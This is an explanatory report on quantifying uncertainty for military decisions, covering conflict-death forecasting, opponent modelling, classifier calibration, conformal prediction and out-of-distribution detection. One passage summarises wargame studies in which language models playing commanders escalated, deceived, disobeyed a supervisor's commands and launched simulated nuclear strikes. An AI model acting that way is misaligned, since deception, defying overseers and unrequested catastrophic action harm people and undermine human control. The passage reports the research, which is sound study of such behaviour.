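Granovetter's crowd shows why it helps to test explanation, prediction and prescription separately. A team with records of ten gatherings at which all 100 people took part could correctly predict that all 100 will join the next one, without knowing anything about thresholds. But the team could only guess which single person to persuade to stay at home. Military users often need the prescription, because a commander wants to know what a patrol or a shipment of fuel would change.

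The participants' paper, *Does big data serve policy?*, reports that methods used alone missed parts of the structure underlying the simulated worlds. It concludes that to serve policy, social science would have to "endure more failure" and "maintain more uncertainty" than current institutions support.

A failure in such a test is more informative than a success. If a method cannot recover fixed rules from plentiful data, it is unlikely to do better in a real town, where the rules change and the data are poor. Success shows only that the method can recover the kinds of rules that programmers thought to write.

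### Forecasting deaths in real conflicts

The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), has tested forecasts against real wars. In its earlier competition, teams predicted changes in the number of conflict deaths, and a model that always predicted no change beat most of their models. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a second competition that asked for whole probability distributions. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths have the same average, 1.2, but call for different preparations.

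Thirteen teams submitted 24 contributions forecasting monthly deaths in conflicts involving a state, either for every country or for squares about 55 kilometres wide across Africa and the Middle East. Forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023 could use data only up to the previous October. The teams also forecast July 2024 to June 2025 before it happened, which is the stronger test because nobody could tune a model to the answers.

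The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of *x* deaths or fewer, and *y* is the number that occurred, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx,$$

where the second term is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Hegre and colleagues compare a forecast that gives 90% to no deaths and 10% to 101 deaths with another that gives 50% to no deaths and 50% to 120. If nobody dies, the confident forecast scores 1.01 and the hesitant one 30. If 101 people die, the confident forecast scores 81.81 and the hesitant one still scores 30. The hesitant forecast has the better average only if the deadly outcome happens more than about 36% of the time. In the real data, 87% of country-months and about 99% of monthly squares had no deaths at all.

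Those zeros make simple forecasts hard to beat. Across 2018–2023, predicting no deaths anywhere scored 56.84 at the country level, where lower is better. The Conflictology benchmark, which treats a country's last 12 monthly death counts as equally likely values for each coming month, scored 49.36. Carrying the latest month's count forward scored 158.16, mainly because it scored 679 in 2023. It must have predicted an average of more than 600 deaths per country per month that year, when the true average was 54.

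*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the strongest entries for the small squares. A classifier estimates the probability of any deaths in a square, and a second model, trained only on squares with deaths, estimates how many there would be. If the classifier gives 3%, 30 of the forecast's 1,000 sample values come from the second model and the other 970 are zeros. The table compares the entry's scores with those of a forecast of no deaths anywhere.

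| Year | No deaths anywhere | Mittermaier and colleagues | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1444 | 0.1300 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.1154 | 0.1010 | 12% |
| 2020 | 0.1319 | 0.1180 | 11% |
| 2021 | 0.9398 | 0.9246 | 2% |
| 2022 | 1.1375 | 1.1274 | 1% |
| 2023 | 0.2236 | 0.2147 | 4% |

The score for predicting no deaths equals the average number of deaths per square per month, so the table also shows that deaths in these regions rose about tenfold between 2019 and 2022. The model's absolute gain stayed between about 0.009 and 0.015 throughout. The model seems to have anticipated some of the routine violence but very little of the increase. Its yearly score correlates at 0.99998 with the number of deaths, so the score mostly reflects how deadly the year was.

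The researchers argue that the small differences are meaningful. In a simulation, they found that score differences of this size probably reflect sizable differences in forecast quality when nearly all the true values are zero. Their models also clearly beat the benchmarks in a comparison limited to countries and years with some violence. That comparison is less convincing, because leaving out the peaceful cases also leaves out the false alarms, which favours forecasts that exaggerate the risk.

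The model was better at predicting where people would die than when. For one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, it put the chance of no deaths above 99%, but a significant number of people then died there. Mittermaier and colleagues do not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but they point out that some of the apparent randomness of conflict may come from missing data, for example about the motives of the main actors.

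PRIO reported in February 2025 that Conflictology was leading at both the country and the local level in forecasts of the true future. Mittermaier and colleagues later wrote that the organisers' evaluation ranked their models first among all contributions for the small squares, though "contributions" may not include the organisers' own benchmarks. So Conflictology, which uses a year of recent history, performed at least nearly as well as far more elaborate models.

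The British, German and Canadian governments use these forecasts anyway but rarely disclose how, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026). Canada's defence department and armed forces launched their own fatality-forecasting challenge in 2024. If a warning led a government to prevent a massacre, the forecast would count as a false alarm, and the forecasters might never learn why. The forecasts are also far too coarse for the convoy, which needs to know about one road tonight. Each forecast covers a square of about 3,000 square kilometres for a month.

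### Representing an opponent

Conflict forecasts also leave out an opponent's reaction to the convoy's plans. Analysts can use several rival models, a set of probabilities or a game to represent their uncertainty about what an opponent will do. These methods differ in what they assume about the opponent's aims.

An analyst using rival models lists the opponent's possible aims and gives each one a weight. Suppose an opponent who wants to stop supplies would block the northern road 40% of the time, while one who is saving forces for a battle elsewhere would block it 5% of the time. With equal weights, the probability of a blockage is 22.5% and the convoy should go south. It should go north if the analyst gives the aim of stopping supplies a weight below one third. New evidence can shift the weights, but the opponent may have planted that evidence, for instance by letting a few convoys through.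 The method also assumes that the opponent's true aim is on the list.

An analyst who cannot justify any weights can say only that the probability lies between 5% and 40%, without assuming anything more about the opponent's aims. The expected delay in the north is then between 0.3 and 2.4 hours, against one hour in the south, so the range does not show which is better. If better intelligence narrowed it to between 5% and 15%, the north would be better at every value.

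Game theory allows the opponent to respond. Suppose the opponent can now block either road, but not both, and a blockage adds six hours on whichever road the convoy takes. The delays in hours are:

| | Opponent blocks north | Opponent blocks south |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy goes north | 6 | 0 |
| Convoy goes south | 1 | 7 |

An opponent who knows that the convoy always goes north can delay it by six hours every time, or by seven if it always goes south. If the convoy chooses its route by tossing a fair coin, its expected delay is 3.5 hours whatever the opponent does, and no other strategy guarantees a shorter expected delay. This guarantee holds only if the opponent does not learn how the coin landed.

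This worst-case calculation assumes the opponent's only aim is to delay the convoy. A real opponent may want to capture fuel or keep the northern road open for its own trucks. If the opponent blocks the north 5% of the time and never blocks the south, the convoy loses an average of 0.3 hours by always going north and 0.65 hours by tossing the coin. The coin toss then loses an extra 0.35 hours to guard against a threat this opponent doesn't pose. The calculation also covers only the moves in the table, so it offers no protection if the opponent finds a way to block both roads.

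Bayesian games model an opponent who responds strategically and whose aims are uncertain. The analyst assigns a probability to each possible type of opponent, and each type chooses the move that best serves its aims. This is more realistic than assuming pure hostility, but the analyst must estimate what each type wants and how likely it is, usually from very little evidence.

### Language models as simulated commanders

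A language model can play the opponent without a predefined table of moves or list of aims. The analyst describes a situation in words, even one they had not planned for, and the model proposes an action. But its choices still reflect assumptions about what commanders want. These assumptions come from its training, and the analyst cannot readily inspect them.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a study that put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in the role of national decision-makers facing cyberattacks and invasions. All five escalated to a statistically significant degree, sometimes suddenly, and most produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. A later study of twelve models, among them GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, found deception and catastrophic actions that nobody had asked for. Some models disobeyed a supervisor's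 commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning did not remove the behaviour. Developers have since released several generations of newer models, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

Help Net Security mentions no human teams playing the same scenarios, so its account doesn't show how closely the models resemble human players. Escalation alone does not show that a model is unrealistic, because people escalate in wargames too. A proper comparison would give people and models the same scenario and information, then compare how often each group chose each action. Comparing only averages would not be enough, because a model could match people's average level of aggression without reproducing the unusually cautious commanders or the reckless ones.

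Running a model thousands of times measures only how much the model's answers vary, and real commanders may vary much more. More runs can narrow the interval around a wrong number, as with O'Hagan's simple machine.

Rare actions are the hardest to compare because human games are slow and expensive. If 30 human teams play a scenario and none uses a nuclear weapon, the true rate among such teams could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 games with no nuclear use, and the players would still know they were in a game.

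## Uncertainty in machine-learned predictions

A vehicle classifier is easier to check than a model of an opponent because someone can record which vehicles actually drove past. Engineers can therefore measure how closely the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, and they have several ways to improve that match. Most of these methods work well while conditions stay the same but much less well when conditions change.

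### Why a network's score is not a probability

The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces a raw score *z* for each class. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The softmax formula turns raw scores of 2 for "truck", 1 for "bus" and 0 for "car" into 67%, 24% and 9%. It doesn't ensure that answers with a score of 67% are right 67% of the time, even though the scores look like probabilities.

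Training tends to push the scores too high. It adjusts the network's weights to raise the score of the correct class on the training recordings. Even after the network classifies nearly all of those correctly, training can still raise their scores by making the raw scores larger. Doubling raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the score for "truck" to 87%, although the network gives the same answer and is no more likely to be right. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern networks are often overconfident.

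Softmax also divides all of the probability among the listed classes, so a classifier with classes only for trucks, buses and cars may still give one of them a very high score for an image of a tractor.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts *N* answers into groups by confidence, with *n*ₛ answers in group *s*, and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

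$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{n_s}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_s - \mathrm{conf}_s\big|.$$

Suppose a classifier gives half its answers with 80% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is then 0.075. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration, but a useless classifier can also achieve it. For example, if 32% of passing vehicles are cars, a classifier that always answers "car" with 32% confidence has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, and so penalises uninformative answers.

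### Methods and their costs

In the table, a "pass" is one run of a network on one input.

| Method | Work beforehand | Work for each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Fit one number on held-back examples | One pass |
| Bayesian network by sampling | A long sampling run in place of ordinary training | One pass for each sampled network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if the network already uses dropout | Often dozens of passes |
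| Deep ensemble | Train several networks, often five | One pass for each network |
| Evidential network | Train with a different objective | One pass |
| Split conformal prediction | Sort the errors on held-back examples | One pass |

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number *T* before applying softmax. The engineer chooses the *T* that gives the highest overall probability to the correct classes of held-back examples. With *T* = 2, the inflated scores of 4, 2 and 0 return to 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence in "truck" falls from 87% to 67%. The predicted class never changes. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) states that the ranking of inputs by uncertainty also stays the same, though this is strictly true only with two classes. Temperature scaling therefore does little to show which predictions are doubtful.

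A Bayesian network keeps many sets of weights instead of one. Bayes' rule gives each set of weights *ω* a probability that depends on how well it fits the data *D* and on a prior distribution chosen beforehand. The prediction is the average over *S* sets drawn from that distribution:

$$p(\omega \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \omega)\,p(\omega), \qquad p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \omega_s).$$

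Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a standard way to draw the sets of weights. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape where better-fitting weights lie lower. The program gives the ball a random push, calculates where it rolls, records the position and repeats. Every roll takes many calculations over the training data, so the method is slow for large networks. The engineer also has to choose a prior for perhaps millions of weights, and nobody has real prior knowledge about them.

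Monte Carlo dropout is a cheaper approximation. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units during training, and engineers normally disable it afterwards. Here they leave it on and run the same input *N* times, each time with a different random selection *m*ᵢ:

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x, m_i), \qquad \mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x, m_i) - \bar{y}\big)^2.$$

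In MC dropout, the average over repeated passes through the network is the prediction, and the variance estimates epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to simulated images of landmines, grenades, projectiles and rockets, with 100 passes per image. The network classified one clean image correctly with an uncertainty of 0.222. When the researchers altered the image in ways the human eye would miss, the network misclassified it, with uncertainties between 0.278 and 5.614.

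They take this as a sign that the method can flag unreliable answers. But the network also classified a noisy training image correctly with an uncertainty of 0.839, higher than for three of the five wrong answers, so no single threshold would separate right answers from wrong ones even in these few examples. The values are also hard to interpret as risks, because 0.839 is well above 0.25, the maximum variance of a probability.

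For a deep ensemble, engineers train several networks of the same design from different random starting points and average their probabilities. Suppose five networks give "truck" probabilities of 90%, 90%, 80%, 30% and 10%. The average is 60%, the same as if all five had given 60%. The spread indicates epistemic uncertainty, whereas agreement on 60% would suggest that the recording is ambiguous. But *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues, 2025) points out that ensembles do not automatically disagree about unfamiliar inputs. All five networks learned from the same recordings and can make the same mistake.

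Some ensembles use less computation by deriving several varied members from a single network. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) reports that its version ranked in the middle of the methods compared on one standard image test and matched or beat full ensembles on harder ones. In its comparison of pretrained models, however, every method derived its members from one trained network, so none had truly independent members.

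An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence *e*, zero or more, for each of *K* classes. A common version converts these amounts into probabilities and an overall uncertainty *u*:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1), \qquad p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

With three classes and no evidence, each class has a probability of one third and *u* is 1. Evidence of 27, 0 and 0 gives "truck" a probability of 93% and *u* = 0.1. Evidence of 14, 13 and 0 also gives *u* = 0.1, but with "truck" at 50% and "bus" at 47%, because there is plenty of evidence for both. The method takes little computation and its results are easy to read. However, the amounts of evidence are learned outputs, and nothing guarantees that they will be small for an unfamiliar vehicle.

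In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) develops a related network that can assign belief to a set such as "truck or bus" without dividing that belief between the two. She reports that the network handled disturbed and unfamiliar inputs better than traditional approaches.

### A 90% guarantee from 99 examples

Split conformal prediction produces an interval or a list of possible answers, with a guaranteed rate of including the right one. It works with any model and has four steps:

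1. Train the model and hold back *n* further examples, called calibration examples.
2. Give each calibration example a score that is larger when the model is more wrong. For a predicted delay, this can be the difference between the predicted and actual hours.
3. Sort the scores. If *α* is the acceptable failure rate, the threshold is the score in position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
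4. For a new case, report every answer whose score would not exceed the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.7 hours and the model predicts a delay of 2 hours, the interval runs from 1.3 to 2.7 hours. For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability given to the correct class. If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the system lists every class with a probability of at least 20%. For the vehicle with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, it would list "truck or bus".

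If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, which keeps it from exceeding the threshold. This guarantee formally requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 100 cases would not change their joint probability distribution. If the network is badly overconfident, the method compensates with longer lists.

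Like calibration, the 90% coverage is an average, so coverage can be lower on gravel than on concrete. Coverage also depends on which 99 examples the engineer collected, and for any one set the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. If a convoy can accept failure on at most one day in 200, the engineer needs at least 199 examples to guarantee the required 99.5% coverage. With exactly 199, the threshold is the largest error among them. Ninety-nine short clips of three passing trucks provide much less information than clips of 99 different trucks, because clips of the same truck resemble each other.

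### A rare vehicle in 223 recordings

*Robust Decision-Making in the Internet of Battlefield Things Using Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cobb, Jalaian et al., 2021) describes an Army Research Laboratory experiment that tested whether better probabilities lead to better decisions. The experiment compared an ordinary neural network with a Bayesian one on vehicle sounds.

The data were 223 recordings, totaling just over ten hours, of nine classes of vehicle driving past three microphones. The researchers cut them into pieces of about ten seconds and turned each piece into an image of sound frequency over time. Class A made up 32.2% of the pieces, but class G made up only 1.5%, or 49 pieces. The researchers treated class G as the most threatening, so they assigned a loss of 1.00 to missing it and 0.01 to any other error.

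Both networks had the same design. The researchers trained the ordinary one in the usual way and sampled the Bayesian one's weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They repeated the comparison on seven random splits of the data, holding out 40% of the recordings for testing each time. The training sets contained between 12 and 39 pieces of class G, depending on the split.

The researchers then compared two ways of turning probabilities into an answer. One picks the most probable class. The other picks the answer *h* with the smallest expected cost,

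$$R(h \mid x) = \sum_k p_k\, C(k,h),$$

where *C*(*k*, *h*) is the cost of answering *h* when the vehicle is really *k*. Suppose the network gives all nine classes the same probability, one ninth. Answering G has an expected cost of 8 × 0.01/9, or 0.009. Any other answer costs (1.00 + 7 × 0.01)/9, or 0.119, so the system should answer G. In general, with these costs, G is the best answer whenever its probability exceeds one hundredth of that of the most probable other class.

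The table gives averages over the seven splits, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Ordinary network | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| **Most probable class** | | |
| Overall accuracy | 80.3% (3.2) | 84.1% (2.7) |
| Class G accuracy | 14.7% (10.4) | 17.3% (15.6) |
| Total cost | 24.8 (7.8) | 24.3 (8.9) |
| **Smallest expected cost** | | |
| Overall accuracy | 76.5% (3.8) | 73.0% (6.0) |
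| Class G accuracy | 74.8% (20.4) | 94.4% (8.3) |
| Total cost | 10.0 (6.9) | 5.0 (1.4) |

Most of the reduction in cost came from the decision rule, which cut the ordinary network's cost from 24.8 to 10.0 without any change to the network. When both networks gave the most probable class, the Bayesian network's cost was barely lower than the ordinary network's. When both used the rule, the Bayesian network's cost was half the ordinary network's, and its results varied much less between splits.

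The rule also produced more false alarms, and overall accuracy fell by 11.1 percentage points for the Bayesian network and 3.8 for the ordinary one. Judging from the totals, in which each error outside class G counts as 0.01, the rule saved the Bayesian network about 21 misses of class G in an average split and added about 170 errors on other vehicles. That trade is worthwhile if a miss really is 100 times worse. But soldiers who receive that many false warnings may begin to ignore them, and the cost table does not include this.

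The evidence for the Bayesian network itself is weaker than the averages suggest, because the comparison used only seven splits of one small collection and the ordinary network's results varied so widely that the two ranges overlap. The rule depends on probabilities of around 1%, which an overconfident network sets too low. Temperature scaling also raises small probabilities, takes very little computation, and might have removed much of the Bayesian network's advantage. Cobb and colleagues did not test temperature scaling, dropout or an ensemble.

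They also did not test unforeseen scenarios. They split the data by recording, which sensibly keeps pieces of one recording from appearing in both training and testing. But all the recordings came from the same collection, with the same nine classes and microphone arrangement, so the test did not include a new kind of vehicle or an unfamiliar road surface.

### When conditions change

In the classic comparison of uncertainty methods, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly distorted images, but its calibration error rose significantly as the distortion grew. Ensembles did best under strong distortion, and five members gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network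 did not bring the same gain, so the advantage came from combining different networks rather than from size. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated part of the comparison with four-member ensembles and closely reproduced the results.

Temperature scaling fails in new conditions because it corrects only the overconfidence present in the held-back examples. When rain or blur makes the classifier less accurate but leaves its raw scores high, correcting those scores requires a larger temperature, *T*, and nobody yet has labelled examples from the new conditions to fit one.

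More recently, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under real changes, such as new hospital scanners and wildlife cameras in new places. They got the best results from ensembles of foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data, after training them further for each task. Temperature scaling each member before averaging worked better under changed conditions than scaling the average.

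For single models, adding photographs of textures, equal to about 10% of the calibration examples, improved calibration under changed conditions, even for medical scans that look nothing like textures. This is attractive for military use because it requires no guess about what the change will be. In ensembles, however, adding the photographs often made calibration worse. Improving calibration in changed conditions also often worsened it in familiar ones, so an engineer has to decide how much to distort the confidence figures in familiar conditions to make them more reliable in changed ones.

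Results from satellite and aerial images are less encouraging. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 pretrained networks and one untrained baseline on such images with simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise. At the middle of five levels of cloud, the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average calibration error of 0.400, and temperature scaling did not reduce it (0.403). Networks pretrained on everyday photographs had a lower error, 0.241, though the two groups had been about equal on clear images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy across the networks was 15%, and they were still overconfident.

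Other remedies helped only under some conditions. An ensemble slightly improved one network under light and moderate cloud but made it worse under the heaviest cloud. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Setting aside the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on clear images, but the benefit vanished as the distortion grew, because many wrong answers had high confidence scores.

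The two studies disagree about ensembles less than they seem to, because they tested different kinds. Roschewitz and colleagues combined three separately trained models. Lehmann and colleagues trained several final layers on top of one unchanged network, so if cloud distorts that network's output, every member receives the same distorted input. Five final layers on one network are therefore a poor substitute for five networks, although a small battery-powered device could run them more easily. The distortions were artificial, and training the whole network further might have helped. Buyers of such models will struggle to find out, because none of the 152 papers on them that the researchers checked reported a calibration score.

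### How much conformal coverage can be lost

A change in conditions also breaks the counting argument behind conformal prediction. If mud makes the model's errors larger, the next score is more likely to land in the last ten places than in a random one. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on the damage. They allow the engineer to give each calibration example a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and show that

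$$\text{loss of coverage} \le \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i d_i}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole data set's probability distributions before and after the new case and example *i* swap places. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the examples are independent and *t*ᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions that example *i* and the new case are drawn from, then *d*ᵢ is at most 2*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ².

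Ordinary conformal prediction gives all 99 examples a weight of 1. If every *t*ᵢ is 0.05, coverage falls by at most 9.7 percentage points, so a 90% interval still covers the truth at least 80% of the time. If every *t*ᵢ is 0.5, the guarantee falls to about 16%. Actual coverage may be much higher, because the formula gives the worst case. A change that doesn't affect the sizes of the model's errors doesn't reduce coverage.

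Weights help when some of the examples are recent. Suppose 90 recordings come from dry ground, at a distance of 0.5 from today's conditions, and nine come from the same wet ground as today. With equal weights, the guarantee is only about 22%. Giving the dry recordings a weight of 0.01 raises it to about 84%, but it also widens the interval, because the threshold must now be at least as large as the largest of the nine recent errors.

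In a test on Australian electricity data that drifted over time, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% coverage target for a substantial period, while the weighted version stayed close to it. But electricity companies quickly learn the true figures, whereas a unit at the front may not learn which vehicles passed its sensors the night before. The engineer must also fix the weights without looking at the data, and cannot measure how much unseen conditions differ from past ones. If an opponent does something entirely new, every past example may be so different from the present one that no choice of weights gives a useful guarantee.

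### How far to trust a language model's confidence

Language models write an answer one word or word-piece at a time, which makes confidence harder to define. The probability of a particular sentence is low even when the model is sure of its meaning, because there are many ways to phrase it. Researchers have four main options:

- Combine the probabilities of the words in the answer.
- Ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree in meaning.
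- Ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage.
- Train a small classifier to predict errors from the model's internal activity.

As with the simulated commanders, agreement among a model's repeated answers shows only that the model is consistent. For example, a model that has learned an outdated map may recommend the same destroyed bridge all five times it is asked.

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, allow a clear test of uncertainty methods because some of their answers are plainly right or wrong. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave models a screenshot and an instruction, then checked whether the models clicked in the right place. They tested 27 uncertainty methods on four models with published weights and eight methods on three commercial models. All three companies have since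 released newer models.

The table shows how well one version of stated confidence separated wrong clicks from right ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong click had lower stated confidence than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2 | 0.556 | 0.524 | 0.966 |
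| ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.711 | 0.695 | 0.817 |
| OSWorld-G | 0.703 | 0.478 | 0.880 |
| UI-Vision | 0.723 | 0.516 | 0.636 |

On ScreenSpot-V2, Gemini was right only 45% of the time, but its stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly. GPT-5.4 was right 87% of the time, but its stated confidence separated them little better than chance. A user who can reject doubtful answers might prefer Gemini, despite its lower accuracy. Even perfect separation wouldn't show that the confidence is calibrated, because a model could state 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one.

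The rankings of methods did not carry over well from models with published weights to commercial ones. Among the models with published weights, rankings on different models and tests had an average correlation of 0.705. Between one of those models and the commercial ones, the average was 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An army that picks a method by testing it on a freely available model therefore cannot assume that the method will suit a commercial one. Methods that use a model's internal activity were the most reliable on the models with published weights. Companies that sell access over a network do not expose that activity, which is one reason for a military user to run its own copy of a model.

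Kumar and colleagues also used conformal prediction to draw a circle around each click that should contain the centre of the target 90% of the time. For Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro, the circles did so 88.4% of the time. On the same test, the circles for the models with published weights needed a radius of 833 to 1,547 pixels. A circle that size covers much of an ordinary screen, so it can contain the target's centre 90% of the time and still give very little information about where to click.

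Combining several uncertainty measures may be safer than relying on one. Kotelevskii and colleagues found that one measure was good at catching errors on familiar images but poor at spotting unfamiliar ones, while the reverse was true of another. Their combined measure did well at both tasks, and they report robust results on generated text too.

Sometimes the input is familiar but does not contain the answer. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* separates this loss of evidence from distribution shift. If a planner asks whether a bridge on the northern road is intact, and the drone video stops before the bridge comes into view, the footage may still look just like the training data, so a check for unfamiliar images would not flag it. The right confidence is whatever the planner would have had without the video. A model that answers "intact, 95%"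 because most bridges in its training videos were intact gives the planner false assurance and no new information.

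## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

A separate check can catch vehicles that are not among a classifier's classes, such as the tractor in the previous section, by comparing each recording with the training data and raising an alarm if it finds nothing similar. Kaplan, Cho and colleagues (2018), writing for an Army audience in *Uncertainty-aware Artificial Intelligence for More Effective Decision Making*, said that uncertainty should be low when an input is representative of the training data and high when it is not. Researchers have several overlapping names for this task, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) covers four of them together.

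### A nearest-neighbour detector

Two recordings of the same truck can differ at almost every instant, so comparing raw sound works badly. Detectors usually compare features instead. These are the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, from which it calculates the raw class scores, and training tends to give recordings of the same class similar features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, built a detector on them that works as follows:

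1. Run every training example *x* through the network and store its features *φ*(*x*), typically a list of a few hundred numbers.
2. Divide each list by its overall magnitude, *z* = *φ*(*x*)/‖*φ*(*x*)‖, so that only the pattern of features matters.
3. Calculate *z*\* for the new input in the same way and measure its distance from every stored list.
4. Take the distance to the *k*-th nearest one, *z*₍ₖ₎, and flag the input if that distance exceeds a threshold *λ*:

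$$r_k = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert > \lambda.$$

The engineer needs only familiar examples to set the threshold. Suppose the engineer has 1,000 held-back recordings of known vehicles and can accept a false-alarm rate of 5%. The engineer sorts the recordings by their distance to the tenth-nearest training example, from smallest to largest, and uses the 950th distance, 0.30, as the threshold. A truck at 0.12 then passes, and a tractor at 0.55 sets off the alarm. Using the tenth-nearest example prevents a single unusual training recording from making everything near it count as familiar.

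This procedure fixes the rate of false alarms in familiar conditions, but the rate of missed detections depends on which unfamiliar inputs appear. Suppose a roadside sensor records 400 vehicles a day, two of them of unfamiliar kinds, and the detector catches 70% of unfamiliar vehicles. It will raise about 20 false alarms a day and 1.4 correct ones, so only about one alarm in 15 will be correct. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more unfamiliar vehicles.

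### Other measures of unfamiliarity

Score-based detectors use the classifier's own output and need no stored examples. The simplest flags an input when its highest softmax probability is low. But softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10. The energy method keeps the overall size of the scores by calculating

$$\log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

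where *z*ⱼ is the raw score for class *j*. The result is 2.4 for the smaller scores and 12.4 for the larger ones. Familiar inputs tend to produce larger values, so a small value suggests an unfamiliar input.

Other uncertainty estimates can serve as scores. *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (Kulkarni and Reddy, 2026) found that an ensemble's uncertainty reacted more strongly to severe disturbances, while an evidential network ranked doubtful cases slightly better.

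Density-based detectors fit a probability distribution to the training data and flag inputs in regions of low probability. The Mahalanobis method fits one bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and measures how far a new input lies from the centre, in standard deviations. This can go wrong if trucks on concrete and trucks on gravel form two separate groups, because the centre of a single distribution then falls between them, where the training data contains no trucks. Sun and colleagues tested their network's features and found that these did not follow a bell-shaped distribution.

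The table gives some of Sun and colleagues' results for a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, including trucks, ships and dogs. Each figure is the percentage of unfamiliar images that a detector missed when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. The average includes a fifth set of images, not shown.

| Detector | House numbers | LSUN scenes | Textures | Places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
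| Highest probability | 59.7 | 45.2 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| Energy | 54.4 | 10.2 | 55.2 | 42.8 | 38.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 9.2 | 67.7 | 23.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 28.0 | 18.5 | 26.7 | 47.8 | 29.2 |

The nearest-neighbour detector has the best average of the four but is not the best on every set. Energy and Mahalanobis have almost the same average but fail on different images. An engineer who tested only on house numbers would choose Mahalanobis, which misses five in six photographs of places.

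A training method that pulls examples of the same class closer together reduced the nearest-neighbour detector's average miss rate to 11.1%. But it still missed 38.8% of images from a collection of other everyday objects, which look much more like the training data than house numbers do. Military cases, such as a new model of truck, may often be of this harder kind.

### Generative models and the workshop's proposal

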